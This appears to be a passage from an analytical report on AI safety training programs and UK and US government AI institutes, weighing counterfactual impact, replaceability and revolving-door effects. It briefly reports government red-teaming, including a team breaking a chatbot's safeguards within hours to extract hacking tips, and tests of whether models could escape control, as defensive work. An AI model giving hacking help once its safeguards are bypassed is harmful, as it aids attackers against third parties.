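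Senior researchers seem to have attracted each other. Hogarth (2024) recalls in *AI Safety Institute* that in July 2023 a potential recruit told him he might hire some good people, but doubted he would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth announced that Irving was joining. By then the institute had 23 technical researchers, and by 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100.

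| Person | Came from | Role in the taskforce or institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director, announced September 2023 |
| David Krueger | Cambridge, where he led a group on deep learning and alignment | Helped plan the research, left after about six months |
| Jade Leung | FHI and GovAI, then OpenAI | Joined October 2023, later chief technology officer, now vice-chair |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | Research director, announced October 2023, stepped back by February 2024 |
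| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Research director from April 2024, now chief scientist |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Research director, announced February 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | The prime minister's office | Director, announced September 2023 |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Interim director until August 2026 |
| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser on AI and startup founder | Director since August 2026 |

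The research leaders came from labs and universities, while the directors had worked in the prime minister's office, worked for an intelligence agency or made a career of advising ministers. This division of labor seems sensible. It also means a safety researcher who joins the institute will probably shape what it studies more than how it deals with ministers.

Leung is the main exception. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's adviser on AI, dividing her time between the prime minister's office and the institute. No other former safety research group member listed in the table has held a post as close to a head of government.

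Her job covered much more than safety, though. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), the government's announcement, emphasized the benefits of AI and economic growth. She moved to part-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes the AI minister, who thanked her for building the institute, for an AI deal with Ukraine, and for AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centers. A donor who worries about how fast AI is developing might count the growth zones against her.

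Program alumni can also contribute to government work without taking government jobs. Apollo Research, which came out of MATS, became a taskforce partner in October 2023 and worked with it on the risk of losing control of AI systems. A placement survey would miss this work because it would record Apollo's staff as working at a nonprofit.

### What the institute's staff have changed

Of the institute's outputs, its evaluations are the easiest to connect with a particular senior hire, Jade Leung. *Jade Leung*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, describes designing and overseeing them as one of her key responsibilities. They test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack and, more speculatively, whether it could escape its designers' control. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. It also released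 Inspect, its software for running such tests, which other governments and some leading developers now use. Some of the credit for tests that alumni at those developers run in Inspect therefore belongs to the institute's engineers.

Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who helped found Harvard's student AI safety group, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a team that attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. In 2026 the team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. This is about as much direct influence as a government tester has over a product, and it depends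 on the company also wanting the fix.

It's harder to say who did what in larger publications. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists dozens of contributors, including Leung, Irving and Summerfield. An alum's name on that list would show only that she contributed something.

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the institute when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (10 Downing Street's *We need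 to draw a line in the sand*).

Heads of government rarely repeat a research group's conclusions in public, as Burnham did, but he also had other reasons to speak out. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Two days before the hearing, he had also talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Without the letter, he might have said something similar but with less authority.

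De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and neither came from a lab. Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer, has a civil service background, though he has worked on AI safety since the taskforce's early days and used to lead the institute's research teams. The researchers who supplied the letter's evidence presumably include some who trained in safety groups, but anyone tracing the institute's influence through signatures would miss their contribution.

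### Testing without the power to stop a release

The institute can't order a company to delay a model. Ilott and Leung stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses a model as safe, and that it can't publish all its results because some are sensitive. So an evaluator there may find something alarming, tell the company and a few officials, and never learn whether the warning made a difference.

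She also can't test a model that the company won't share. In spring 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published findings six days after the company announced it. But by September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a government spokesperson replied that the two still worked together closely, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. These accounts are compatible, and if the Financial Times was right, good relations with a lab's staff didn't guarantee access even for the best-funded institute in the world.

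Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to define the institute's role in law, which they expected to give it more power and independence. A legal right to test models would make evaluators less dependent on contacts at the labs, so having those contacts would probably add less to an evaluator's value.

### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security.

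VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment, which was not yet official. The unnamed sources feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to its concern for the very long-term future would compromise the agency's objectivity. It is hard to know how many employees felt this way. These employees objected to the views he would bring, and a donor who paid to place safety researchers in government might have wanted those views there. The critics therefore had a fair point about influence, even though he had strong technical qualifications for running the tests.

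The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Its leadership changed several times in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then at Anthropic, became director but soon lost the post. The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

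The administration and Anthropic were on bad terms that year. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the company in June, after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. Hogarth had counted every year a recruit spent at a lab as a gain for the British taskforce, but in Washington, if the Post was right, a job at Anthropic was enough to disqualify the director. The center tests Anthropic's models, so there was a real conflict of interest, but Burns could have stayed out of decisions about the company. An agency that bars everyone with lab experience would also struggle to find people who can test frontier models.

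Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over CAISI in April and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official described his appointment as interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director while he looked for a permanent one. The center has since been renamed CAISSI.

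A researcher who joined early in 2025 and stayed would have worked under at least three directors in 18 months. She might still have influenced individual tests, but a two-year research plan or one director's promise to publish results would have been worth much less.

### Politics, nationality and pay

The British institute has had political upheaval too, but it has mostly grown. Since 2023, Britain has had three prime ministers and a change of governing party. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) mentions that the government has also scrapped DSIT, the institute's original home. The institute's budget nevertheless reached £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used, nearly nine times the American center's $10 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers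 promised another £120 million in October 2026.

Experienced staff have also moved elsewhere in the British government when their posts ended. Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Both would appear as losses in a count of the institute's current employees, although their knowledge is still in government.

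Ministers can also narrow what an institute works on. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, added a team on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the work wouldn't change, and research on alignment and on how AI influences people continued. Still, a researcher trained to study discrimination by AI systems would have had little reason to join after that announcement.

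Many graduates of training programs can't apply for some of these jobs. American agencies can generally hire only citizens and nationals for ordinary civil service posts, and with few exceptions only citizens can get clearance to see secret material. Britain is more open, as Davies shows. Its civil service can hire Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other foreigners, but it reserves certain posts for British nationals, and security vetting normally requires several years of residence in the country. An Indian citizen who finished a fellowship in Berkeley could apply to the London institute if she had the right to work in Britain, but she would have little chance at the American one.

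Pay is an obstacle for all candidates. Perrigo reports that Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI, but thought the move was worth it because she believed a public body should be making decisions about AI. People who accept such a cut probably care more than most about the mission, but some good candidates with children or student debt can't afford it, whatever they believe. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced a San Francisco office, partly to reach people who wouldn't move to London, though the institute's salaries there compete more directly with the labs'.

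### Policy fellows paid by outside donors

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the main funder behind Horizon fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows focused too much on one group's worries about future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as biased algorithms. They also saw a commercial conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune it distributes, had invested in Anthropic. Both companies might benefit if Congress required licenses for advanced AI that smaller competitors couldn't easily get.

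Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, rejected the charge and said the program did not exist to promote particular policies. The host office also decides whether to take a fellow and what she does there, which is a good reason to doubt that donors control fellows directly. It doesn't fully address the worry about selection, because a donor doesn't need to give orders if the program tends to admit people who already share the donor's concerns and would sincerely tell a senator, for example, that AI could escape human control.

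Other fellowships raise the same problem with different funders. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congressional offices have few technical staff of their own, so if Congress turned away every outside-funded fellow, it would lose both groups and rely more on lobbyists. Disclosing who pays the fellows, and keeping them off bills that affect their funders' investments, would deal with the clearest conflicts without excluding them all.

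### From government to the labs

People also leave government for the companies they tested or regulated. Elizabeth Kelly stopped running the American institute in 2025 and joined Anthropic the same year. Saffron Huang, who had been on secondment at the British taskforce, was publishing research as an Anthropic employee by 2025. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf until two years after he left office.

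The taskforce's first progress report says its staff are subject to similar rules, which can require departing officials to seek approval for a new job or limit what they do in it. These rules stop the crudest abuses, but they can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report on a company in her last months because she hopes to work there.

Researchers have studied this "revolving door" in other parts of government. Their findings differ, partly because they measured different things. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' skills presumably hadn't changed, so clients had been paying partly for access to the senator.

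The evidence on patent examiners is more worrying for a testing institute. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other prospective employers. This leniency led the office to issue worse patents, judging by how often later inventors cited them.

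In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, across 284 civil cases. On the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to make the lawyers tougher, probably because winning hard cases showed employers what they could do. The results for some subgroups better fit the explanation that lawyers go easy on cases to win favor with future employers.

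Hiring from government may also make a company more careful. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) compared financial firms before and after they hired someone from a regulator, and found that several measures of risk fell in the following quarter. The firms may have hired regulators because they had already decided to take fewer risks, so the hires didn't necessarily cause the drop.

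An evaluator at a government institute is in some ways more like the lawyers than the patent examiners. She has no patent or license to grant as a favor, and she would impress most labs by breaking a famous model's safeguards in six hours. But much of her work is confidential, so a lab could also reward her for keeping a bad result quiet, which the public would find much harder to notice than a lenient patent. The institute could test for this by having a second team repeat some evaluations without knowing the first team's results, then checking whether evaluators who later joined a lab had reported fewer problems with its models than the second team did.

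## Whether the person would have entered the field anyway

Xander Davies's work at the UK AI Security Institute may not be a success for student groups, even though he helped found one at Harvard. Someone who starts such a group is presumably interested in AI safety already, and he might have reached the institute, or somewhere like it, without the group.

Nobody has measured well how many alumni would have entered the field without their programs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay called this the "Golden Egg" among the questions his data left open and said he couldn't think of a way to answer it. A few programs have published estimates for courses and camps held years ago, mostly based on surveys of their own participants.

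### Added people and added months

A program's effect on entry is the difference between two shares of the same group of people:

effect on entry = share in the field with the program − share who would have been in the field without it

A program's placement rate is the share of its participants who go on to work in AI safety. Nobody can observe the share who would have done so without the program, because the same people can't both attend it and not attend it. Suppose a program costs $1 million and takes 100 people, 80 of whom end up working in AI safety. That is $12,500 per placement, but the cost per person added to the field is higher if some of the 80 would have entered it anyway.

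| In the field with the program | In the field without it | Effect on entry | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 people | About $16,700 |
| 80 | 70 | 10 people | $100,000 |
| 80 | 80 | None | No one added |

All three versions of the program would report the same 80 percent. The effect could even be negative. One alum told MATS that the program had made them feel out of place among AI safety researchers and slowed their involvement.

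The answer also depends on when the effect is measured. Suppose that without the program, 40 of the 80 would have been in the field by the six-month mark, and the other 40 would have arrived a year later. A perfect comparison at six months would show an effect of 40 people. The same comparison at two years would show none, because all 80 would have entered by then anyway. The program would have added nobody to the field in the long run, but it would have brought 40 people in a year early, for a total of 40 extra person-years of work.

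Acceleration means that a program brings people into the field sooner than they would have entered anyway, and it is naturally measured in months. The total is the number of people in the field each month minus the number who would have been there without the program, added up over all months. In this example, that gives 480 months, or 4.8 for each of the 100 participants. Someone who would never have entered otherwise adds to the total every month she stays. A program that reports "people we brought in or accelerated" as one number therefore counts a person whose whole career in the field is due to the program the same as one who may have entered only a few weeks sooner.

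How much an early start matters depends on how long the work will be useful. If only the next four years count, someone who joins after 18 months instead of two years contributes 25 percent more. Over 30 years, the same head start adds less than 2 percent.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people who are mostly new to the field into small research teams. In 2024, Arb Research published an assessment of the camp that its organizers had commissioned. Based on a survey and a search into the careers of 101 participants, Arb estimated that 5 to 10 percent had become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

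Among 101 people, that is only five to ten researchers, so a few mistaken judgments would change the result a lot. If the true count were six instead of eight, each researcher would cost a third more. The judgments are also hard to make, because someone who did no safety research before the camp and plenty afterward looks like a success for the camp even if she had already decided to change careers and chose it as her first step. Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested, and that some who seemed to make a leap may not have needed the camp to do so.

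Arb also had a conflict of interest, since its client was the organization it was assessing, but it doesn't seem to have flattered the camp. It estimated that the camp led at most one in ten participants to become researchers, a far less impressive figure than most placement rates. The estimate is still a judgment about what people would have done otherwise, and nobody compared participants with similar people who did not attend.

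### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact has published enough data about one of its early courses to work out several costs per person. In 2022 it received 450 applications for an introductory course on AI alignment and offered 342 places, at a cost of about £440 per student. Judging by the application forms and CVs, 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later looked up the alumni online and sent them a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of them were working more or less full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

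The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of those 105 people. But dividing by 105 credits the course with everyone who joined the field over two years, including people who were already planning to when they applied. BlueDot checked the applications and found that 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans for doing so. Only 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. If the course redirected those 20 and nobody else, it cost about £7,500 per person redirected.

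Even £7,500 is too low if some of the 20 would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot's analysis concludes that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but its closing summary counts all of them. If "most" means 15, the cost per person rises to about £10,000. There is good reason to think that some people changed their minds independently of the course, because ChatGPT came out between the application forms and the survey, and AI was suddenly all over the news. A student with no career plans in January 2022 had many more reasons to think about AI safety two years later, even without a course.

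The estimate also errs in the other direction, because people often say on an application form that they want to change careers and then don't. If a quarter of the 85 would have lost interest or failed to find a way in, the course redirected about 41 people instead of 20, at roughly £3,700 each. BlueDot accepted three in four applicants, so its selection can't explain much of the result, but the applicants had selected themselves by signing up for a course on AI alignment. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that nobody can know which of people's later steps a course caused, because they take it when they're already interested.

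BlueDot also knew little about who attended. Facilitators had a form for reporting attendance but usually didn't fill it in. The 342 are therefore people who got an offer, and some of the 123 "graduates" may have dropped out after a week. Any dropouts who went on to work in AI safety would be evidence that people could enter the field without the course.

BlueDot claims that the course accelerated the 85 people with existing plans, who said in the survey that it had helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them. BlueDot doesn't say how many months sooner, but if the average was six, the course gained about 42 years of work from this group. The 20 redirected people would each have to stay in the field for about two years to match that. The acceleration could easily be the bigger benefit or close to nothing, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

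BlueDot says its courses have improved greatly since then, with better exercises and trained facilitators. Someone who takes a course in 2026 also has many more competitors for jobs afterward. So the cost per person in 2022 is not a good guide to the cost now.

### What MATS alumni said

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents thought their publication from during or since the program "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The survey did not report that 78 percent wouldn't be in the field without MATS. The two claims are easy to confuse because, by coincidence, 78 percent also said they were working on alignment.

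Only 68 percent of the 72 respondents, or about 49 people, had published anything, so the 78 percent who gave MATS some credit for a publication are presumably a share of those 49. In that case, they number about 38, which is just over half of the respondents and a quarter of all alumni from the first four cohorts. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, which takes much less work than a conference paper.

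Combining "possibly" with "probably" also hides a wide range of estimates. Suppose "possibly" means a 25 percent chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" means 75 percent. MATS would then be responsible for about 20 percent of the publications if everyone in the group answered "possibly", and nearly 60 percent if everyone answered "probably". MATS could settle this by publishing the two answers separately.

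Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months. These figures are the closest thing to a published estimate of how much a research fellowship speeds people up, but they cover papers and forum posts, not when someone got a job. Respondents also may not have treated the answers as mutually exclusive. One alum, who had organized two conferences, said that "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", but also ticked both that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and that it had sped it up by more. These answers conflict, because MATS can't have sped up an event that would never have happened without it, though perhaps the alum was giving different answers for the two conferences.

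A few of the written answers are more convincing than the percentages. One alum said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and if that's right, it might outweigh dozens of ordinary placements. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, but was less than 70 percent sure that the change was a good one. A third thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

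MATS asked a better-timed question of its next cohort, in the winter of 2023–24. At the start of the program, before fellows could feel grateful for it, they said what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

| What fellows would have been doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Alignment research on their own, without a mentor | 24% |
| Working at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
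| Alignment research on their own, with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Perhaps 37 percent would have been doing alignment research anyway, though most of them without a mentor. The estimate covers only one winter, so it doesn't show how many would have made a career in the field. Someone who would have spent that winter in class might have joined a safety team the following year, while someone doing unpaid research alone might have run out of savings by March and gone back to software.

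### Fellows who would have come unpaid

In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have done MATS without a stipend, compared with 35 percent in an earlier survey. A worried donor could take this as a sign that MATS selects people so committed that they would have entered the field anyway.

Willingness to attend for a low stipend is some evidence that a person would have entered the field anyway, but it doesn't show that they could have. A physics graduate may be willing to live on savings for ten weeks and still have no mentor and no idea which problems matter. The alumni who named low stipends also had practical reasons for doing so. Some had other funding or a job to go back to, and MATS already gave them housing and food. Their answers are better evidence about the effect of the stipend. For up to a third of fellows, the money may have made no difference to whether they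 came.

MATS used the earlier survey in deciding to lower its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more fellows on the same budget. It recognized that alumni were answering with hindsight and that the survey left out anyone who had found the stipend too low to join. It had also heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower rate. If the people it lost this way had the fewest savings, the cut may have excluded some who most needed a program to enter the field.

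### MATS's case for speed

When critics questioned in 2026 whether MATS participants would have entered the field anyway, a member of its team replied that its main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He said that there were many cases where MATS was the only reason someone got hired, but that this was not the aim. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants. He added that if they had a better option, such as a full-time job at METR or the UK AI Security Institute, they would presumably take it, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious. Other programs have similar goals. ARENA, for example, lists speeding up participants' move into AI safety as one of its four criteria for success.

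The reply is reasonable as a statement of goals, especially for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. But the argument about better offers shows only that MATS was each fellow's best option at the time, not how much better it was than the next one. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort wrote that without MATS they would have done the Astra Fellowship, another program in Berkeley, or else their PhD research, so MATS may not have saved that person any time.

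Trying to get people into the field sooner also changes whom a program should admit. Suppose a star applicant has a 90 percent chance of entering the field without the program and a 95 percent chance with it, while an outsider's chance would rise from 20 to 50 percent. If only entry matters, the star would have to be six times as productive as the outsider to justify admitting her instead. If the program also gets the star into a job a year sooner, she could be the better choice even if she were only twice as productive. MATS expects most of its impact to come from its best applicants, so admitting people who would probably have entered the field anyway is consistent with its goals.

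The months gained have to be weighed against the time mentors spend. Of the mentors MATS surveyed that winter, 95 percent said that taking on one more fellow would have taken away from their own projects. Six months of a talented newcomer's work is well worth a few dozen hours of a senior researcher's time. But if the newcomer would have started at about the same time anyway, the mentoring is a net loss unless her project was worth those hours.

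If the goal is to get people into safety jobs sooner, programs could publish the number of months between each person's application and first full-time safety job, which none of the estimates above include. The average would not show a program's effect without a comparison with people who did not attend, but it would at least measure what MATS says it is trying to improve. It would also include the delay when someone goes on to another fellowship, as some of the alumni in Clay's data did.

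### Why participants are poor judges

Alumni know their own lives far better than any evaluator, so it seems sensible to ask them what a program did for them. Economists have checked such answers against randomized experiments, which admit people to a program by chance and use those left out to show what would have happened without it.

One such experiment tested the American government's main job training program for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s, with 20,601 applicants at 16 sites. A later survey asked participants whether the program had helped them get a job or do better at work. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2005, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*) compared the answers with the program's measured effects. Nobody can observe the effect on one person, so they estimated it for subgroups and checked whether members of the subgroups that gained most were more likely to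 say the program had helped. They found little evidence of any relationship. A second method, which compared people at the same rank in the treatment and control groups' distributions of outcomes, gave the same result.

People tended to say the program had helped if their earnings had gone up since they joined, if they were doing well in the job market, or if they had received certain kinds of training. These things are easier to notice than how their lives would have gone without the program. But earnings often rise after someone joins a job program, because people tend to join when they are out of work, and many of them would have found a job anyway.

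The same shortcut would be very misleading in AI safety. An alum who was a bored programmer in 2022 and now works at a safety institute sees a big change between her life before the fellowship and after it. She may give little weight to whether the institute existed in 2022 (it didn't) or was later looking for people like her (it was). BlueDot makes the same before-and-after comparison when it cites an increase from 18 to 123.

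Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, extended the work to three experiments with job programs. In two of them, participants' evaluations were essentially unrelated to the estimated effects. In the third, a program in Connecticut, the relationship was modestly positive, mainly among older participants, and they suspect this was because the question was better worded. The questions evaluators usually ask may therefore be part of the problem.

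A business plan competition is a closer match for a selective fellowship. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in one that included an experiment and awarded winners an average of $50,000. He asked winners to imagine having lost and losers to imagine having won. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their businesses survive and grow. Losers also greatly overestimated how much it would have helped theirs grow, so a program can't correct for the overestimate by asking rejected applicants what they think they missed. McKenzie couldn't tell from the answers which groups had gained the most.

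Some evidence is more encouraging. Jakiela reports that participants in a study of cash grants and training for young people in Africa had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programs affected their choice of occupation. The losers in McKenzie's study were also fairly accurate about whether they would be running a firm if they had won, although he notes that the effect was so large that they had little room to overestimate it. People may be better at judging whether they would have changed occupation than how much better they would have done. If so, their answers may be more reliable about entering a field than about skill or the quality of a paper. But MATS alumni resemble McKenzie's winners, who got the question about survival wrong.

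AI safety alumni also have social reasons to give a program too much credit. They may depend on it for references, or want it to keep its funding so that their friends can attend. Pride can have the opposite effect, since a researcher who has done well may prefer to think she would have succeeded without help. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Programs can at least ask better questions. On the application form, they could ask each person how likely she is to be working in AI safety in two years if she gets in and if she doesn't. Applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate the difference, so it would help to hide the answers from the people choosing the fellows. In the survey afterward, programs could distinguish participants who would never have entered the field otherwise from those who would have entered later, and ask how much later. These answers would still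 be guesses, and testing them requires a comparison with people who did not attend.

### Dividing credit between two programs

Suppose every program knew exactly what its participants would have done without it. Their claims could still add up to too much. Imagine someone who takes an introductory course, program A, and then does a research fellowship, program B. Her chance of entering the field depends on which of them she attends:

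| Programs attended | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

Without Program A, her chance would have been 40 percent instead of 70, so Program A can claim 30 percentage points. Without Program B, it would have been 20 percent, so Program B can claim 50 points. Both claims are right, but they add up to 80 points, while the two programs together raised her chance by only 60, from 10 to 70.

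The course alone adds 10 points and the fellowship alone adds 30, but together they add 60, perhaps because the course prepares her to make good use of a mentor. Each program's claim includes the whole 20-point bonus, so adding the claims counts it twice and makes the total 20 points too high.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this. Each program's share is the amount it adds when the programs are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If A comes first, it adds 10 points and B then adds 50. If B comes first, each adds 30. A's share is therefore the average of 10 and 30, which is 20 points, and B's is the average of 50 and 30, which is 40, so the shares add up to the total of 60.

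The orders are only a way to share out the bonus fairly, so they include one in which the fellowship comes first, even though hardly anyone takes an introductory course after a research fellowship.

This problem arises in practice because real programs overlap. In 2023, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed BlueDot's alignment course. If a BlueDot student then did MATS and got a job, both programs could truthfully say that she might not have got it without them. Suppose 100 people went through programs A and B, at a total cost of $1 million. A donor relying on the two programs' separate claims would conclude that the money had added 80 people to the field at $12,500 each, when it had actually added 60 at about $16,700 each.

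Programs can also claim too little credit. Suppose A and B are rival fellowships, and someone has a 10 percent chance of entering the field with neither, 50 percent with either one, and 60 percent with both. Each program can claim only 10 points, because her chance would be 50 percent with the other alone. Yet if both closed, her chance would fall by 50 points. The fellow who would have gone to Astra if MATS didn't exist is in roughly this position.

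A donor deciding whether to stop funding one program should therefore use that program's own claim, which assumes everything else stays in place. In the first example, closing A would lose 30 points, even though its Shapley share is only 20. The Shapley value is for adding up the achievements of several programs, or for dividing the cost between donors who funded different ones.

It also requires four probabilities for each kind of participant when there are two programs, eight when there are three, and 32 when there are five. Most of these describe histories that never happened to the person. Even a shared database such as Talent Commons wouldn't contain the probabilities needed to divide the credit for her.

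## Whether someone equally good would have filled the post

When a lab hires an alum, it usually turns somebody else down. Even if a program can show that the alum would never have entered the field without it, the rejected candidate might have done the job almost as well. Replaceability is the extent to which the next-best candidate would have done the same work in the same post. The hiring manager knows who that candidate was, but the program rarely does.

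### What a placement adds

Suppose an alum would produce 10 units of useful safety work a year in a lab job and 4 in whatever she would do otherwise. The runner-up would produce 8 in the lab job and produces 5 in her current nonprofit job. If the lab hires the alum, the two of them produce 15 units in total. If it hires the runner-up, they produce 12. The placement therefore adds 3 units a year, though the program might claim credit for all 10 that the alum produces.

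The same calculation works for any pair of candidates:

value of the placement = (alum in the post − alum elsewhere) − (runner-up in the post − runner-up elsewhere)

The lab cares only about the difference between 10 and 8. For the field, what the runner-up does after her rejection matters too. If she left AI safety for advertising, the field would get only 10 from the two candidates, 2 less than if the lab had picked her, even though the lab chose the better candidate.

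The forum post *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that caring a lot about doing good should count against an applicant, because she would probably do something valuable even if she were rejected. Few managers will turn down their best applicant for that reason. Helping the runner-up find another good job is more practical. A 2025 memo, *More sharing of top candidates*, asks organizations to pass on the names of finalists who impressed them but didn't get an offer. If that raised the runner-up's output elsewhere from 5 to 7, the alum's placement would add 5 instead of 3, as long as the runner-up didn't displace anyone there.

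### When each hire opens another vacancy

If the lab had hired the runner-up, her nonprofit would have needed to replace her. Suppose it would have hired a software engineer who would produce 3 units there, but who produces 1 unit by volunteering in the evenings if she keeps her current job.

| Person | If the lab hires the alum | If the lab hires the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Alum | 10 at the lab | 4 elsewhere |
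| Runner-up | 5 at the nonprofit | 8 at the lab |
| Software engineer | 1 as a volunteer | 3 at the nonprofit |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

The placement now adds only 1. Because the alum took the lab job, the runner-up stayed at the nonprofit, and the job the engineer would have filled there never opened.

The alum may leave a vacancy too. If her 4 units would have come from a job at a university center, and the center replaces her with a graduate who produces 3 and would otherwise have produced nothing, the placement adds 4 in total. But many fellows come from universities or technology companies, and when a programmer leaves a bank for a lab, the person who replaces her at the bank won't be working on AI safety.

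These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have traced a real chain of this kind in AI safety, but the arithmetic shows what to look for. A chain ends when an employer hires from outside the field, fails to find anyone, or decides not to replace the person who left. If there are empty posts, an additional person who gets into the field fills one of them. If the number of posts is fixed and employers can fill them all, she keeps someone else out, probably a weaker candidate for a less popular job.

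### Whether people or posts are scarce

If the lab had no acceptable runner-up, its post would have stayed empty, and the alum's placement would add 6 units (her 10 minus the 4 she would have produced elsewhere). If twenty other applicants were nearly as good as she was, her placement would add very little. If the lab had the money for another researcher but nobody to supervise one, another good applicant would make no difference until the lab found a supervisor.

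Asking employers how much they value their staff doesn't settle which of these cases is typical. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, discusses a puzzle from the nonprofit's surveys of effective altruist organizations. The median leader said they would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organizations had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year. Perhaps the leaders were comparing each employee with leaving the post empty instead of with hiring the runner-up. Or perhaps they did need more people but had nobody free to train them.

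### What employers say they lack

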